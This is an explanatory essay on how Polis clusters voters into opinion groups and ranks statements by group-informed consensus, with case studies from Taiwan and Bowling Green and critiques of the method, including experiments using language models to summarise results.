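# Colin Megill on Polis: mapping opinion groups and ranking statements by agreement across them

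## How Polis turns votes into a map of opinion groups

Polis is an open-source web tool for finding out what a large group thinks about a question. Participants write short statements in answer to a prompt and vote on each other's statements. Software then sorts the voters into opinion groups of people who voted alike, regardless of age, party or job. Colin Megill founded the project with Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren. Megill, who has a background in social science, told GeekWire in April 2014 that the idea came from the Arab Spring, the financial crisis and the question of how web technology might help large groups coordinate. Bjorkegren had written software at Amazon. Small, an analyst at a cancer research centre in Seattle, helped the other two find the algorithms. Megill's 2023 slides, *Pol.is & The Computational Democracy Project*, date the start of the work to 2012 and add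 Iran's Green Movement and Occupy Wall Street to the motives.

At Occupy, crowds relayed a speaker's words by repeating them aloud, a practice known as the People's Mic. This helped individual speakers reach large crowds but did little to show what quieter people thought. Liz Barry, who later helped set up the Polis nonprofit, quotes Megill in her admiring article *vTaiwan* (2016) as wanting a comment system that could "handle large populations and stay coherent, while preserving minority opinions". The start-up's early customers were mostly market researchers, data scientists and websites looking to replace their comment threads. According to Megill's website, the company released its code at a 2016 summit in Taiwan and became a nonprofit between 2018 and 2020, and Megill moved from chief executive to the board. The nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains the software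 and hosts the main public site.

### Voting without replies

A convener, who may be a person or a body, writes the prompt for each consultation (Polis calls it a "conversation"), chooses the settings and moderates. The convener usually enters some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also add a missing view in at most 140 characters, and the software sends the new statement to other participants, either at once or after the convener approves it. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page, participants' votes count even if they don't finish the survey. The software shows statements in a semi-random order, giving some a better chance of appearing than others.

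Polis has no reply button. Megill explained why in a 2016 post on the Polis blog, which the anthropologist Janet Connor quotes in *Computing consensus* (2026): "Doing away with replies gets you something very special. It gets you a matrix." In a thread of replies, each remark depends on the one before. In Polis, each statement stands alone and participants respond by clicking one of three options, so the whole conversation fits into a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Megill added that people are bad at reading such a table but machines do it well.

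In 2022, in a public discussion at Bard College, Megill gave a different reason. He said that most people on social media read and never write, so a few people produce most of the content, but almost everyone can click. Connor, who is critical of Polis, points out that the justification changed with the audience. The two reasons are compatible, though, because a click is easy enough to draw in more voters and is also the only kind of response that fills a cell. Audrey Tang, the civic hacker who became Taiwan's digital minister, gave another reason in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), which is that trolls have much less reason to troll when nobody can reply. Only the 2016 reason matters for the method itself, because every later step works on the table.

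### Filling the table

The fullest account of those steps is a paper that Megill wrote with four co-authors, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues' *Polis* (2021). The software codes an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. The result is the vote matrix, of which this is an invented miniature:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | +1 | −1 | not seen |
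| Participant B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Participant C | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Participant D | not seen | +1 | −1 |

Most cells in a real table are empty, since few participants vote on more than a fraction of the statements. The next step requires a number in every cell, so the software fills each gap with the average of the votes that statement received. Statement 3 has two agrees and one disagree, an average of +0.33, so participant A gets +0.33 there. This treats A as a typical voter on that statement, which is about the most neutral guess available.

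The software also drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. With so few real votes, their rows would consist almost entirely of averages and would clump in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it from experience.

According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix* page, the clustering involves no language processing, which is why the tool worked in Traditional Chinese without any adaptation. The software would produce the same groups from the same votes if each statement were replaced by a number.

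### Drawing the map

A conversation with 98 statements gives each participant 98 coordinates, which is too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to two. It first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column. It then finds the direction along which the participants are most spread out, followed by the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. Those two directions become the axes of the map. A statement strongly influences an axis when it splits the voters and its votes correlate with votes on many other statements. PCA doesn't label the axes, so people have to interpret them afterwards by checking which statements weigh most on each.

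Political scientists have long made similar maps. Small and colleagues compare theirs with DW-NOMINATE, which places American legislators by their roll-call votes. Polis redraws its map while people are still voting. It starts each new calculation from the previous axes, so a few more votes require only a little more computation.

If everyone agrees with a statement, every entry in its column is +1, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros and the statement has no effect on the map. The map shows disagreement, and common ground has to be found by other means. Subtracting the average also means that a pass is not always neutral. On a statement with an average of +0.8, someone who passes ends up at −0.8, on the same side as those who disagree, though not as far out.

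The subtraction always gives zero for a gap, so someone who voted on few statements lands near the centre, however strong their views. To correct for this, the software multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements in the conversation and Cp is the number that participant voted on. In a conversation with 100 statements, the factor is 2 for someone who voted on 25, almost 3.8 for someone with the minimum of seven votes, and 1 for someone who voted on all 100.

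The correction in effect assumes that the missing votes would have continued in the same direction as the ones already cast. In testing, the full ratio C/Cp (a factor of 4 in the example) corrected too strongly early in a conversation, and taking the square root reduces the effect. Small and colleagues describe this step as "somewhat ad hoc" and report a bug, present in 2021, that counted statements removed by moderators as if participants had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, the bug shrank the factor towards 1 and largely undid the correction.

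### Finding the groups

Polis divides the dots on the plane into groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each dot to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its dots, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Polis runs it first to condense the participants into as many as 100 small clusters, mainly to keep the live display fast, and then again to merge those clusters into the opinion groups that users see.

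K-means requires the number of groups to be set in advance. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by their silhouette coefficient. For each dot, this measure takes the average distance to the other members of its own group (a) and the average distance to the members of the nearest other group (b), and divides b − a by the larger of a and b. A value near 1 means that the dot sits well inside its group, and a value near 0 means that it lies on a border. The software chooses the number of groups with the best overall score. Because this number can change back and forth as votes come in, the display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row.

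The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in its documentation that k-means limits the shapes that groups can take, but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret. A preview page from 2026 still lists PCA and k-means as the method. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, however alike they are.

### Picking the statements that mark a group

A map of opinion groups is of little use to a convener without a description of what each group's members think. For each group and each statement, the software estimates the chance that a member would agree. It adds 1 to the number of agree votes and divides the result by the total number of votes plus 2. These additions keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. A statement whose only vote is an agree scores 2/3 instead of 1, and a statement with no votes scores 1/2.

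The software makes the same estimate for everyone outside the group and divides the group's estimate by theirs. Suppose 80 of the 100 group members who voted on a statement agree with it, compared with 40 of the 200 voters outside the group. The estimates are 81/102 and 41/202, or about 0.79 and 0.20, so a member is nearly four times as likely to agree as an outsider. The software multiplies this ratio by a test statistic that is larger when chance is a less plausible explanation for the gap, which keeps a large ratio based on only a few votes from ranking at the top. The highest-scoring statements become the group's representative statements. The software selects statements that members distinctively accept, and uses ones they distinctively reject only if there are none.

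These statements show what sets a group apart, which may differ from what its members care about most. Polis did not ask participants how much a statement mattered to them, and Small and colleagues list that as future work. Polis multiplies the same estimates of agreement across all the groups to get the group-informed consensus score, which it uses to rank common ground.

### The Uber conversation in Taiwan

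The best-documented use of the method is a consultation on Uber held in Taiwan in the summer of 2015. Uber had "barreled into Taiwan in 2013 with little regard for existing regulations", according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020), and taxi drivers were furious. The consultation ran on vTaiwan, a process that volunteers from the civic-technology community g0v had built at a minister's request after protesters occupied the parliament in 2014. It began with Polis and continued with public meetings.

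The prompt asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. David Moats and Yu-Shan Tseng, University of Helsinki researchers who studied the conversation day by day, observe in *Sorting a Public?* that a yes-or-no question already makes two camps likely. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and ran Facebook ads aimed at a spread of regions and genders, which brought in a varied group but not a random sample of the population.

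Small and colleagues put participation at close to 2,000 people, about 100 of whom wrote nearly 200 statements. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, which is about 27 votes per participant, or some 14% of all possible votes. Moderators removed roughly half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Their removals and the seven-vote rule left 1,238 participants and 98 statements for the analysis. If Moats and Tseng's count is right, the published map leaves out more than a quarter of the people who took part.

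A Polis data scientist recomputed the clusters for each day and found four groups on 15 July, the first day of official voting, three the next day and two the day after. One of the final two groups favoured Uber and ride-sharing, and the other opposed them. This divide ran along the map's first axis, which captured 22% of the variance in the votes. The second axis seemed to track attitudes to regulation. It captured only 6.2% because most people on both sides wanted some regulation, which left little variance for PCA to capture. The clustering used only these two axes, which together captured about 28% of the variance, so the other 72% played no part in assigning people to groups.

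The two groups may not have been clearly separate. Moats and Tseng saw the published map as one long spectrum with a pole at each end, which k-means had divided in two. The opinions at the two poles did differ. Statements typical of the anti-Uber group dealt with public safety, lax rules, unfair competition and a lack of transparency. Those typical of the pro-Uber group praised Uber's service and its drivers' safer driving, and said the company already faced enough regulation.

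Both groups nonetheless accepted a good number of statements. They agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance, that regulation should be fair, that flexible work has value, and that the quality of ordinary taxis was uneven. Often the same topic divided people in one wording and united them in another, as these examples from Small and colleagues show:

| Topic | Where the groups differed | What both accepted |
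|---|---|---|
| Taxi service | Whether taxi drivers have bad manners | Taxi service could improve |
| Regulation | Whether Uber already faces enough of it | Fair rules and insurance matter |
| Safety | Whether Uber's drivers are safer | Safety is a top priority |

Small and colleagues see this as a strength of letting participants write the statements, because a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed the wording that worked. But the shared versions may have won agreement because they are vaguer and safety is hard to oppose. Insurance is the best counterexample, because it is a concrete duty that costs somebody money.

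The convener had raised two of the topics of agreement before official voting began, though participants may well have improved on the wording. The log that Moats and Tseng reproduce shows that the moderator entered "I think Uber drivers should be covered by insurance" on 30 June, two weeks before the vote opened. Another seed statement from that day held that drivers should be free to work for different companies, which is close to one of the seven statements that won almost universal approval. MIT Technology Review instead describes a process of discovery, in which members of each camp, looking for support from the other side, began to post about matters such as rider safety and insurance and refined the wording until they reached the seven statements.

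### What the government did

Tang took the shared statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. MIT Technology Review reports that those talks led the government to adopt new regulations along the lines vTaiwan had produced. Moats and Tseng likewise write that the transport ministry revised several clauses of the relevant rules. Barry, writing from closer to the project, reports that by August 2016 the government had pledged that taxis would no longer have to be yellow and that app-based taxis could operate as long as they did not undercut metered fares. The apps would have to show the driver's identity and an estimated fare, and each ride would be reported for tax.

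The parties bargained in the meetings. In a transcript on the archive SayIt, Tang describes asking each party whether it would compromise. Uber agreed to provide its insurance terms. A taxi fleet offered a new class of cars to compete with Uber if the ministry loosened the rules on pricing, and the minister accepted. Polis had supplied an agenda that both camps had already approved, and it is hard to say how much of the result was due to that agenda and how much to the negotiators. The government had no legal duty to follow either the agenda or the negotiated terms, although the minister who commissioned vTaiwan had promised to be bound by its results.

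The dispute with Uber continued after the settlement. In December 2016, when an amended law was about to take effect, the Taipei Times (2016) was still urging the company in an editorial to meet the ministry's three main demands: accept regulation, pay tax and pay for insurance. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed ride-sharing drivers in Taiwan and identified three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that the rules had made their work legitimate but had also changed what kind of work it was. According to AmCham Taiwan, Uber was in effect forced to join a government programme designed for taxis in late 2019.

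## Megill's case for ranking statements by agreement across groups

Polis is meant to produce results like the insurance and safety rules that both camps accepted in the Uber conversation. To find them, it ranks statements by group-informed consensus, a score that rewards agreement in every opinion group, whatever the groups' sizes. Megill and his co-authors defend this ranking against two more familiar ones, a plain majority count and engagement ranking, which orders a social media feed by the clicks, likes and replies each post is likely to draw.

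### Multiplying agreement across groups

Where N members of a group voted on a statement and A of them agreed, the software puts the chance that a member would agree at (1 + A) / (2 + N), the same estimate it uses to find representative statements. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + N₂) × …

The result is roughly the chance that a panel with one random member from each group would agree unanimously.

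The added 1 and 2 again make estimates based on few votes less extreme. A statement with a single agree in each of two groups gets 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44, instead of 1, while one with 50 agrees out of 50 in both groups gets 0.96. The added 2 also prevents division by zero when nobody in a group has voted.

N includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagree. A group can therefore lower a statement's ranking without opposing it, if most of its members passed because they had no view or found the wording unclear.

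Suppose that a conversation has two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200, and that everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agreement in the group of 800 | Agreement in the group of 200 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Statement Y | 72% | 70% | 71.6% | 0.50 |

Y has the higher score, even though X comes first in a majority count. The two estimates for X are 761/802 and 21/202, or about 0.95 and 0.10. No estimate can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the lowest estimate. Even if all 800 members of the large group agreed with X, its score would still be about 0.10.

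Averaging the two estimates would also put Y ahead of X, but it would penalise lopsided support less. A statement with 100% agreement in one group and 45% in the other averages 72.5%, slightly better than Y, yet its product is only 0.45. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page, the score is more likely to favour an option with 70–80% support in every group than one that a couple of large groups push through. The page also warns that the score can vary a lot with how the software draws the groups.

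### The case against a majority count

Small and colleagues, including Megill, defend the score as protection against "tyranny of the majority", in which a majority repeatedly outvotes the same minority. In the example, 180 of the 200 people in the smaller group did not agree with X. If the groups split the same way every time, the larger group of 800 will win every majority count. Ranking Y first favors a statement with 6.4 percentage points less overall support, but one that most of the smaller group agrees with.

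Megill also objects that voters must squeeze their many beliefs into one vote every few years, as TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024) paraphrases him. In his view, the resulting system often barely reflects what people want and tends toward polarization.

Small and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing political parties to a crude version of PCA, which their own method uses. Parties compress every possible issue into a few bundles, and voters have to give up some of their positions to choose one. Ballot initiatives let people vote on a single issue, but only yes or no, and only after somebody else has drafted the measure.

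A yes-or-no question can miss ideas that opposing groups agree on, as a Taiwanese conversation about caning shows. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. According to MIT Technology Review, they initially split into three groups: those who supported caning, those who opposed it, and those who thought it was too light a punishment. The statements that eventually won agreement were about preventing the crimes rather than caning. By August 2018, the ideas being considered for legislation included alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars.

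This is a good argument for letting people write their own statements, but it doesn't show that multiplying agreement across groups is necessary. A convener could count simple majorities from the same votes, and the top of the list would often be much the same. If 95% of the 1,000 people in the example agree with a statement, at most 50 do not, so at least 150 of the smaller group must agree, and the score can't fall below about 0.75. The seven Uber statements that won almost universal approval would probably have done well under either rule. The rankings differ mainly over statements like X, which a large group loves and a small one rejects, and the reason to use the score in those cases is to protect minorities.

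### Does a small group get a veto?

Because of that protection, X ranks below Y in the example even though 780 people agree with X and 716 with Y, and a believer in majority rule can fairly ask why. The score weighs the groups equally, so each member of a small group has more influence than each member of a large one. If ten more people in the group of 200 agreed with X, its score would rise from 0.10 to about 0.15, while ten more in the group of 800 would leave it at 0.10.

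A single small group, united in opposition, can keep a statement from scoring well even if every other group supports it unanimously. The project's documentation presents this as intentional, though it comes close to a veto. The calculation is the same whether the small group is a vulnerable minority or a privileged one defending its advantages. If proposals with low scores are dropped, the existing rules stay in place, which favors whoever benefits from them.

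The best reply is that officials still decide what to adopt, whatever the ranking. A low score moves a statement down the list but doesn't delete it, and officials can still see that 78% of participants agreed with X and which group did not. They can adopt X anyway and explain why. While voting is open, a participant can also submit a new version without the part that the small group dislikes.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ground this reply in democratic theory. They argue that tools such as Polis rely on a "bridging hypothesis" that a statement counts as representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. They accept this as a reasonable way to represent the public, but hold that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. They would therefore use the results as a guide and warn against making them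 binding.

Megill has taken a similar position in writing, though not consistently. In *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square*, Megill, Barry and Small (2022) describe the Polis map as an input to later processes, which makes it "a relatively safe addition" to them. In the next paragraph, they say that a balanced sample and this kind of ranking, with the results made public, produce "a formidable mandate" that those in power "cannot refuse". A low score works more like a veto as the results become more binding.

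In early 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to work out rules for selling alcohol online, a question that had been stuck for about four years. They agreed on credit-card payment, a limited number of sellers and collection at convenience stores. Megill told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" because the two sides had never had a chance to engage with each other's ideas, and each turned out to be willing to give the other what it wanted. The government wrote the recommendations into a draft bill. A new administration took office that year and withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill never became law.

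### The case against engagement ranking

Megill's criticism of social media starts with the point that a few people write most of the content and the rest read it. Megill made this point in October 2022 at *Rage and Reason*, the Hannah Arendt Center's conference on democracy and social media at Bard College. Steven Mazie, a political theorist who also covers the US Supreme Court for The Economist, was the interviewer. Mazie asked whether Polis could be called a conversation if nobody answered anyone in words. He also asked whether reasoned discussion was impossible if a reply button would turn Polis into Twitter.

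In the transcript that Connor prints, Megill calls writing a post "a high-tax activity", because the writer has to think of a statement, sum up what came before and add something new. Liking a post takes almost no effort, yet Twitter makes writing the main way to drive a conversation. The main action in Polis is voting, which everyone present can manage, and writing comes second. Mazie objected that posting also brings a high reward when someone likes the post, and Megill agreed.

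The Uber conversation supports only part of this. About 5% of the participants wrote statements, so a small minority still did the writing. But the others did more than read, because their votes helped determine which statements ranked highest.

Megill and colleagues make their argument about how feeds rank posts in a paper published a few weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They contrast Polis's score with the ranking algorithms that, according to the work they cite, have helped deepen polarization in democracies around the world. WIRED's *Elon Musk Embraces Twitter's Radical Fact-Checking Experiment* criticizes feeds more harshly, but that criticism is the reporter's, and Megill's remarks in the article are about Twitter's fact-checking tool.

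The example with 1,000 people shows why engagement might be a poor guide to common ground. If X and Y were posts, the group of 800 would give X plenty of likes. Angry replies from the group of 200 could raise its score further, since a simple engagement score counts replies regardless of tone. Y, which most people in both groups mildly accept, might draw few reactions. This won't always happen, because a post that both groups enjoy can also get many likes.

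As an alternative, Megill and colleagues proposed that Twitter extend Birdwatch, the fact-checking tool now known as Community Notes. Birdwatch let users suggest short notes to correct or explain a post, and it favoured notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Under the proposal, users would vote on replies to a post about a political question, and the system would rank the replies in the same way. Birdwatch and Polis both use a method known as bridging-based ranking, but their formulas differ. Birdwatch places people and notes on a continuous scale of viewpoints, whereas Polis sorts people into groups and multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Megill told WIRED that the Twitter version was "a profound breakthrough" in handling a bigger population and more issues.

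### Evidence from social media

WIRED reports that Twitter's own research on Birdwatch found that notes reduced sharing of the posts they appeared on. Many more Democrats than Republicans found the notes helpful, but majorities of both groups found the notes that the system selected helpful. This is some evidence that a bridging rule can find text acceptable to both sides, although agreeing that a correction is useful is easier than agreeing on a policy.

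In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) tested engagement ranking on X, formerly Twitter. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and more conservative on some questions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was switched off.

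Neither change significantly affected how warmly or coldly people felt about the two parties. The experiment supports the view that feed ranking can influence politics, but not the stronger claim that it drives people apart, at least over seven weeks. It also did not test Megill's preferred alternative, because a chronological feed is not designed to find agreement.

Tests of rules closer to Polis's are at an earlier stage. *Signal Boost Autumn 2025* (ncase, 2025) describes a simulated social network in which language models played the users, deciding what to share and whom to follow. The researchers who built it measured how several proposed remedies, including bridging-based ranking, affected political polarization, but ncase cautions that language models imitate people imperfectly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that in June 2025 X was testing a feature to spotlight posts that are popular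 with users who normally disagree. That would be a more direct test on real people, but the rule is like the one in Community Notes rather than Polis's formula.

### A publicly drafted constitution

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, also used the score to directly select principles for training a language model. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles compiled by its staff that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they asked about 1,000 Americans to draft another one on Polis.

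Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the software found two opinion groups. The researchers used the group-informed consensus score to pick statements that both groups supported. They then removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and reworded the results as instructions for training. A low score could keep a statement out of the constitution, so the reply that a ranking is not a decision doesn't apply here.

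This was a research experiment, although Audrey Tang, in SayIt's *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örke* (2023), spoke of the result as though it had become Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's list and compared it with another trained on the company's. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse to answer.

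The researchers didn't train a third model on the statements with the most votes overall, so these results reflect the content of the public's list more than the method of choosing from it. A list based on total votes might have looked much the same, because participants agreed widely on most statements. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle from the public's list to Claude's constitution. The principle encourages respect for disability rights.

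## The view that consensus has to be reached in discussion

A high group-informed consensus score means that people in every opinion group tended to click "agree" on the same sentence. In the 2026 article on Polis, Connor denies that this is consensus. Connor interprets the founders' talks, interviews and papers as treating consensus as a pattern that is already present in people's votes and only has to be found, whereas in deliberative theory people create consensus by talking.

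### Agreement found and agreement made

The contrast draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who traced modern public opinion to the salons and coffeehouses of Europe. There, strangers were supposed to set their private feelings aside, give reasons and arrive at a shared view. Connor acknowledges that nearly everyone in those rooms was a wealthy white man and that Polis is meant to include more people, but objects that it does so by dropping the exchange of reasons.

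That exchange matters because people can agree with the same sentence but mean different things by it. One of the most popular statements in the Uber conversation called for fair regulation of transport that protects no vested interests. A taxi driver could click "agree" to demand that Uber obey the taxi rules, and an Uber driver could click it to demand an end to the taxi companies' privileges. In a discussion, each would soon learn what the other meant, and they would have to settle the difference or admit to it.

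Connor's clearest evidence about the founders' outlook comes from Christopher Small rather than Megill. In a 2018 talk to programmers, Small said that democracies face a "signal problem", the difficulty of gathering information from many people and of agreeing when their signals point in different directions. He added that, without the manoeuvring, backroom deals and horse trading, there are shared ideas that can bring the sides together. Connor objects that this treats political conflict as an obstacle to democracy when it is part of what democracy is for. The Uber settlement fits Connor's view better than Small's, because the parties reached it by trading concessions in meetings.

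Megill told some audiences that Polis has no reply button so that more people will take part, and told others that it keeps the table of votes clean. These reasons are compatible, though Connor is suspicious of the switch between them. In the 2021 paper, Small and colleagues add that without threads, individuals have less power to drag a conversation off topic. These are all reasons for collecting votes, but none of them shows that votes can do what replies do, so Connor's objection still stands even if Megill was consistent.

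### A Dutch association's trial

Connor's article grew out of a complaint by Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The association tried Polis once and gave it up. De la Rive Box told Connor by email that Polis had reported consensus among statements that were unrelated in substance. In his view, only "physical discussion" can produce consensus. The association also worried about data protection, because Polis is American, and began building its own alternative.

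The software had worked as its designers intended. Small and colleagues list among Polis's innovations that its method assumes no relationship between statements, except that people can compare them. Because Polis scores each statement separately, the top of a ranking might hold a bus route, a parking charge and a tree-planting scheme. An official can see from such a list which ideas would meet little resistance, but it isn't a joint position, because nobody has worked out how the items fit together or which to cut if money runs short. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, likewise finds that tools of this kind have a limited ability to handle the meaning of what people write.

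One abandoned trial is still weak evidence. Connor gives neither the prompt nor the number of participants, and found no other public criticism like it. Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, according to the 2021 paper, and does badly with narrow prompts. The trial could have disappointed simply because it had too few people or statements, or too narrow a prompt.

### A gap between Connor's description and the formula

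Connor writes that Polis identifies the statements with the most agree votes "for each opinion group", calls them consensus comments and treats them as that group's shared opinion. Connor confuses a group's representative statements with statements that score well across all groups. A statement that one group loves and another rejects can rank at the top of the first group's representative statements and near the bottom of the ranking across all groups.

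If Connor's description were right, consensus would be trivial, because the software would group like-minded people and then report that they agree. The score actually measures agreement between people who vote differently on other things, which is harder to find and more informative to an official. Correcting the description doesn't answer the main objection, though, because neither measure requires anyone to give a reason.

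### What residents of Bowling Green agreed on

Connor's other main charge is that Polis takes the politics out of public opinion by smoothing over conflict. The best test is a February 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The local newspaper and the American Assembly, an institute at Columbia University, asked residents what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. WKU Herald's *Civic Assembly gives citizens platform to discuss improving Bowling Green* reports 2,025 participants and 225,450 votes, or about 111 each.

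Connor lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. Five are about the price or choice of internet and cable services. Another is that developers who profit from growth are "calling the shots" (143 agree, 4 disagree), and another is that officials with ties to a project should abstain from voting on it (509 to 23). These are specific complaints against people with power, and residents agreed on them by clicking "agree" or "disagree". Connor's own list is therefore good evidence against the charge, at least where people write the statements.

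The list leaves out both the opinion groups and the passes, so it is not Polis's own ranking, and the order might change under the group-informed score. But a statement like the one about the traffic effects of new developments, with 656 agrees and only 20 disagrees, can't have met much open opposition in either of the town's two opinion groups unless one group barely voted on it.

### Consensus statements written by Claude

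The phrase "illusions of consensus" adapts a warning by the researchers Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett, who argue that AI can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. Connor fears a similar illusion in politics, where statements are so general that a group feels united without having agreed on anything it could act on. Most of the evidence comes from an experiment with a language model.

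Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tried out Anthropic's model Claude on the Bowling Green data. Megill was a co-author, and three of the others worked at Anthropic. They hoped to reduce the dozens of hours it takes to analyse a Polis conversation. They also wanted to copy experienced facilitators, who add a statement partway through to test whether they have understood what people agree on. They hypothesised that common ground would emerge faster if participants saw their views reflected back at them.

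Claude could read only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers had it summarise the statements and vote counts in batches and then merge the summaries. The result mentioned general agreement on traffic, public amenities, technology and planning, but did not say what residents had agreed to do about them. The researchers then gave Claude this one paragraph, without the statements or votes, and asked for new statements that were likely to win consensus. It produced six. Four of them cover similar ground to statements that residents wrote:

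| Subject | Claude's statement, in brief | What residents backed | Residents' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | We should advocate for better planning and transport | Consider the traffic impact of any new development | 656 agree, 20 disagree |
| Technology | Changes in technology should connect the community | The city utility should offer internet service to homes | 606 agree, 25 disagree |
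| Amenities | Roads, parks and transit could use more investment | Keep developing downtown and the riverfront for recreation | 144 agree, 3 disagree |
| Handling disagreement | Compromise and understanding can go a long way | Officials with ties to a project should not vote on it | 509 agree, 23 disagree |

Connor points out that Claude's "we" assigns the duty to act to the community at large, while the residents mostly assigned it to local government. The complaints about developers and officials are missing from Claude's statements. Small and colleagues said that Claude captured the typical tone and style of consensus statements in real conversations. Residents never voted on the statements, because that would have required building the feature into Polis.

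The comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, as Connor partly acknowledges, because a model can't restore details missing from the summary it worked from. Later in the same study, the researchers used a newer version of Claude that could read every statement at once, along with each group's votes. Its summaries were much more specific and mentioned bike lanes, the riverfront and the minimum wage. But its account of what both groups agreed on still left out internet prices and officials' conflicts of interest, so the short summary can't fully explain the omissions. Both versions date from the first half of 2023, and neither result shows what a current model would write.

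Putting such statements to a vote, as the researchers proposed, would identify claims that residents reject but do little to filter out vague ones. Hardly anyone would click "disagree" on a wish for a safe and thriving community, so the consensus score would put it near the top. This is the most worrying part of Connor's case, because a model told to write what everyone will accept is likely to produce sentences like that.

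The 2023 paper itself raises other dangers. When the researchers had Claude vote on the residents' statements, its votes were closer to the more progressive group's than to the conservative group's. The researchers argued that participants must know when a conversation contains machine-written statements, and that replacing whole groups of people with simulations would be "catastrophic".

The more detailed summaries also show disagreements that don't appear at the top of a ranking by agreement. One group overwhelmingly supported a fairness ordinance, a local law against discrimination, while the other opposed it, and the groups also split over immigration. A gay resident hoping for legal protection gains little from a list that starts with traffic and cable prices. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* describes the town as finding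 agreement "despite politicians' attempt to sow discord", as though outsiders had caused the dispute. Polis shows divisive statements alongside the shared ones, so officials miss the conflict only if they stop reading at the top of the ranking. That is tempting because the items there are the easiest to act on.

### Bowling Green again, with Google's model

Polis still did not use language models when Connor's article appeared in August 2026, though the nonprofit behind it was experimenting with them. Other organisations apply them to Polis results. The largest case is again Bowling Green, in Warren County, which expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. The county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes in a month-long Polis conversation in 2025. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's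 Jigsaw unit, turned the results into a public report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says that using Sensemaker saved 28 days of work.

In *Democracy in Practice*, a sympathetic essay on three American experiments in public participation, Lukensmeyer (2026) says that the AI did not reduce the input to bland generalisations. She gives the example that it picked up residents' wish for Bowling Green to build its own identity instead of imitating Nashville, the booming city to the south. This wish is more local than anything in Claude's six statements, but it is also easy to agree with and commits nobody to a particular road or building.

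People talked both before and after the vote. Lukensmeyer describes clergy, teachers and business owners holding conversations in living rooms across the county before the website opened. After the vote, according to Warren County, volunteers in eight groups that met monthly reviewed the results, combined them with their own ideas and drafted recommendations. A consulting firm and a steering committee condensed these into nine priorities, which went to the county government in April 2026. Some are concrete, such as an indoor sports complex and a larger convention centre. Others resemble Claude's statements, which suggests that months of discussion can also produce sentences that nobody would oppose. The first priority is to tell the area's story with "oneness", and another is to weave wellness into every area of life.

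### Talking after the vote

The most direct reply to Connor is that Polis was meant to be one stage in a longer process. The 2021 paper describes the opinion map as something "to be fed to subsequent processes", and its diagram of vTaiwan runs from the online vote to face-to-face meetings and then to law. *Listening at Scale with Polis* (2021), by Hypha, a technology cooperative whose members have contributed to the software, calls Polis a tool for supporting decisions, not making them. Bowling Green's organisers also followed the vote with a meeting in 2018, when nearly 250 residents came to a town hall to hear the results. De la Rive Box also wanted people to discuss the statements in person, so he and vTaiwan's organisers agree on more than his rejection of Polis suggests.

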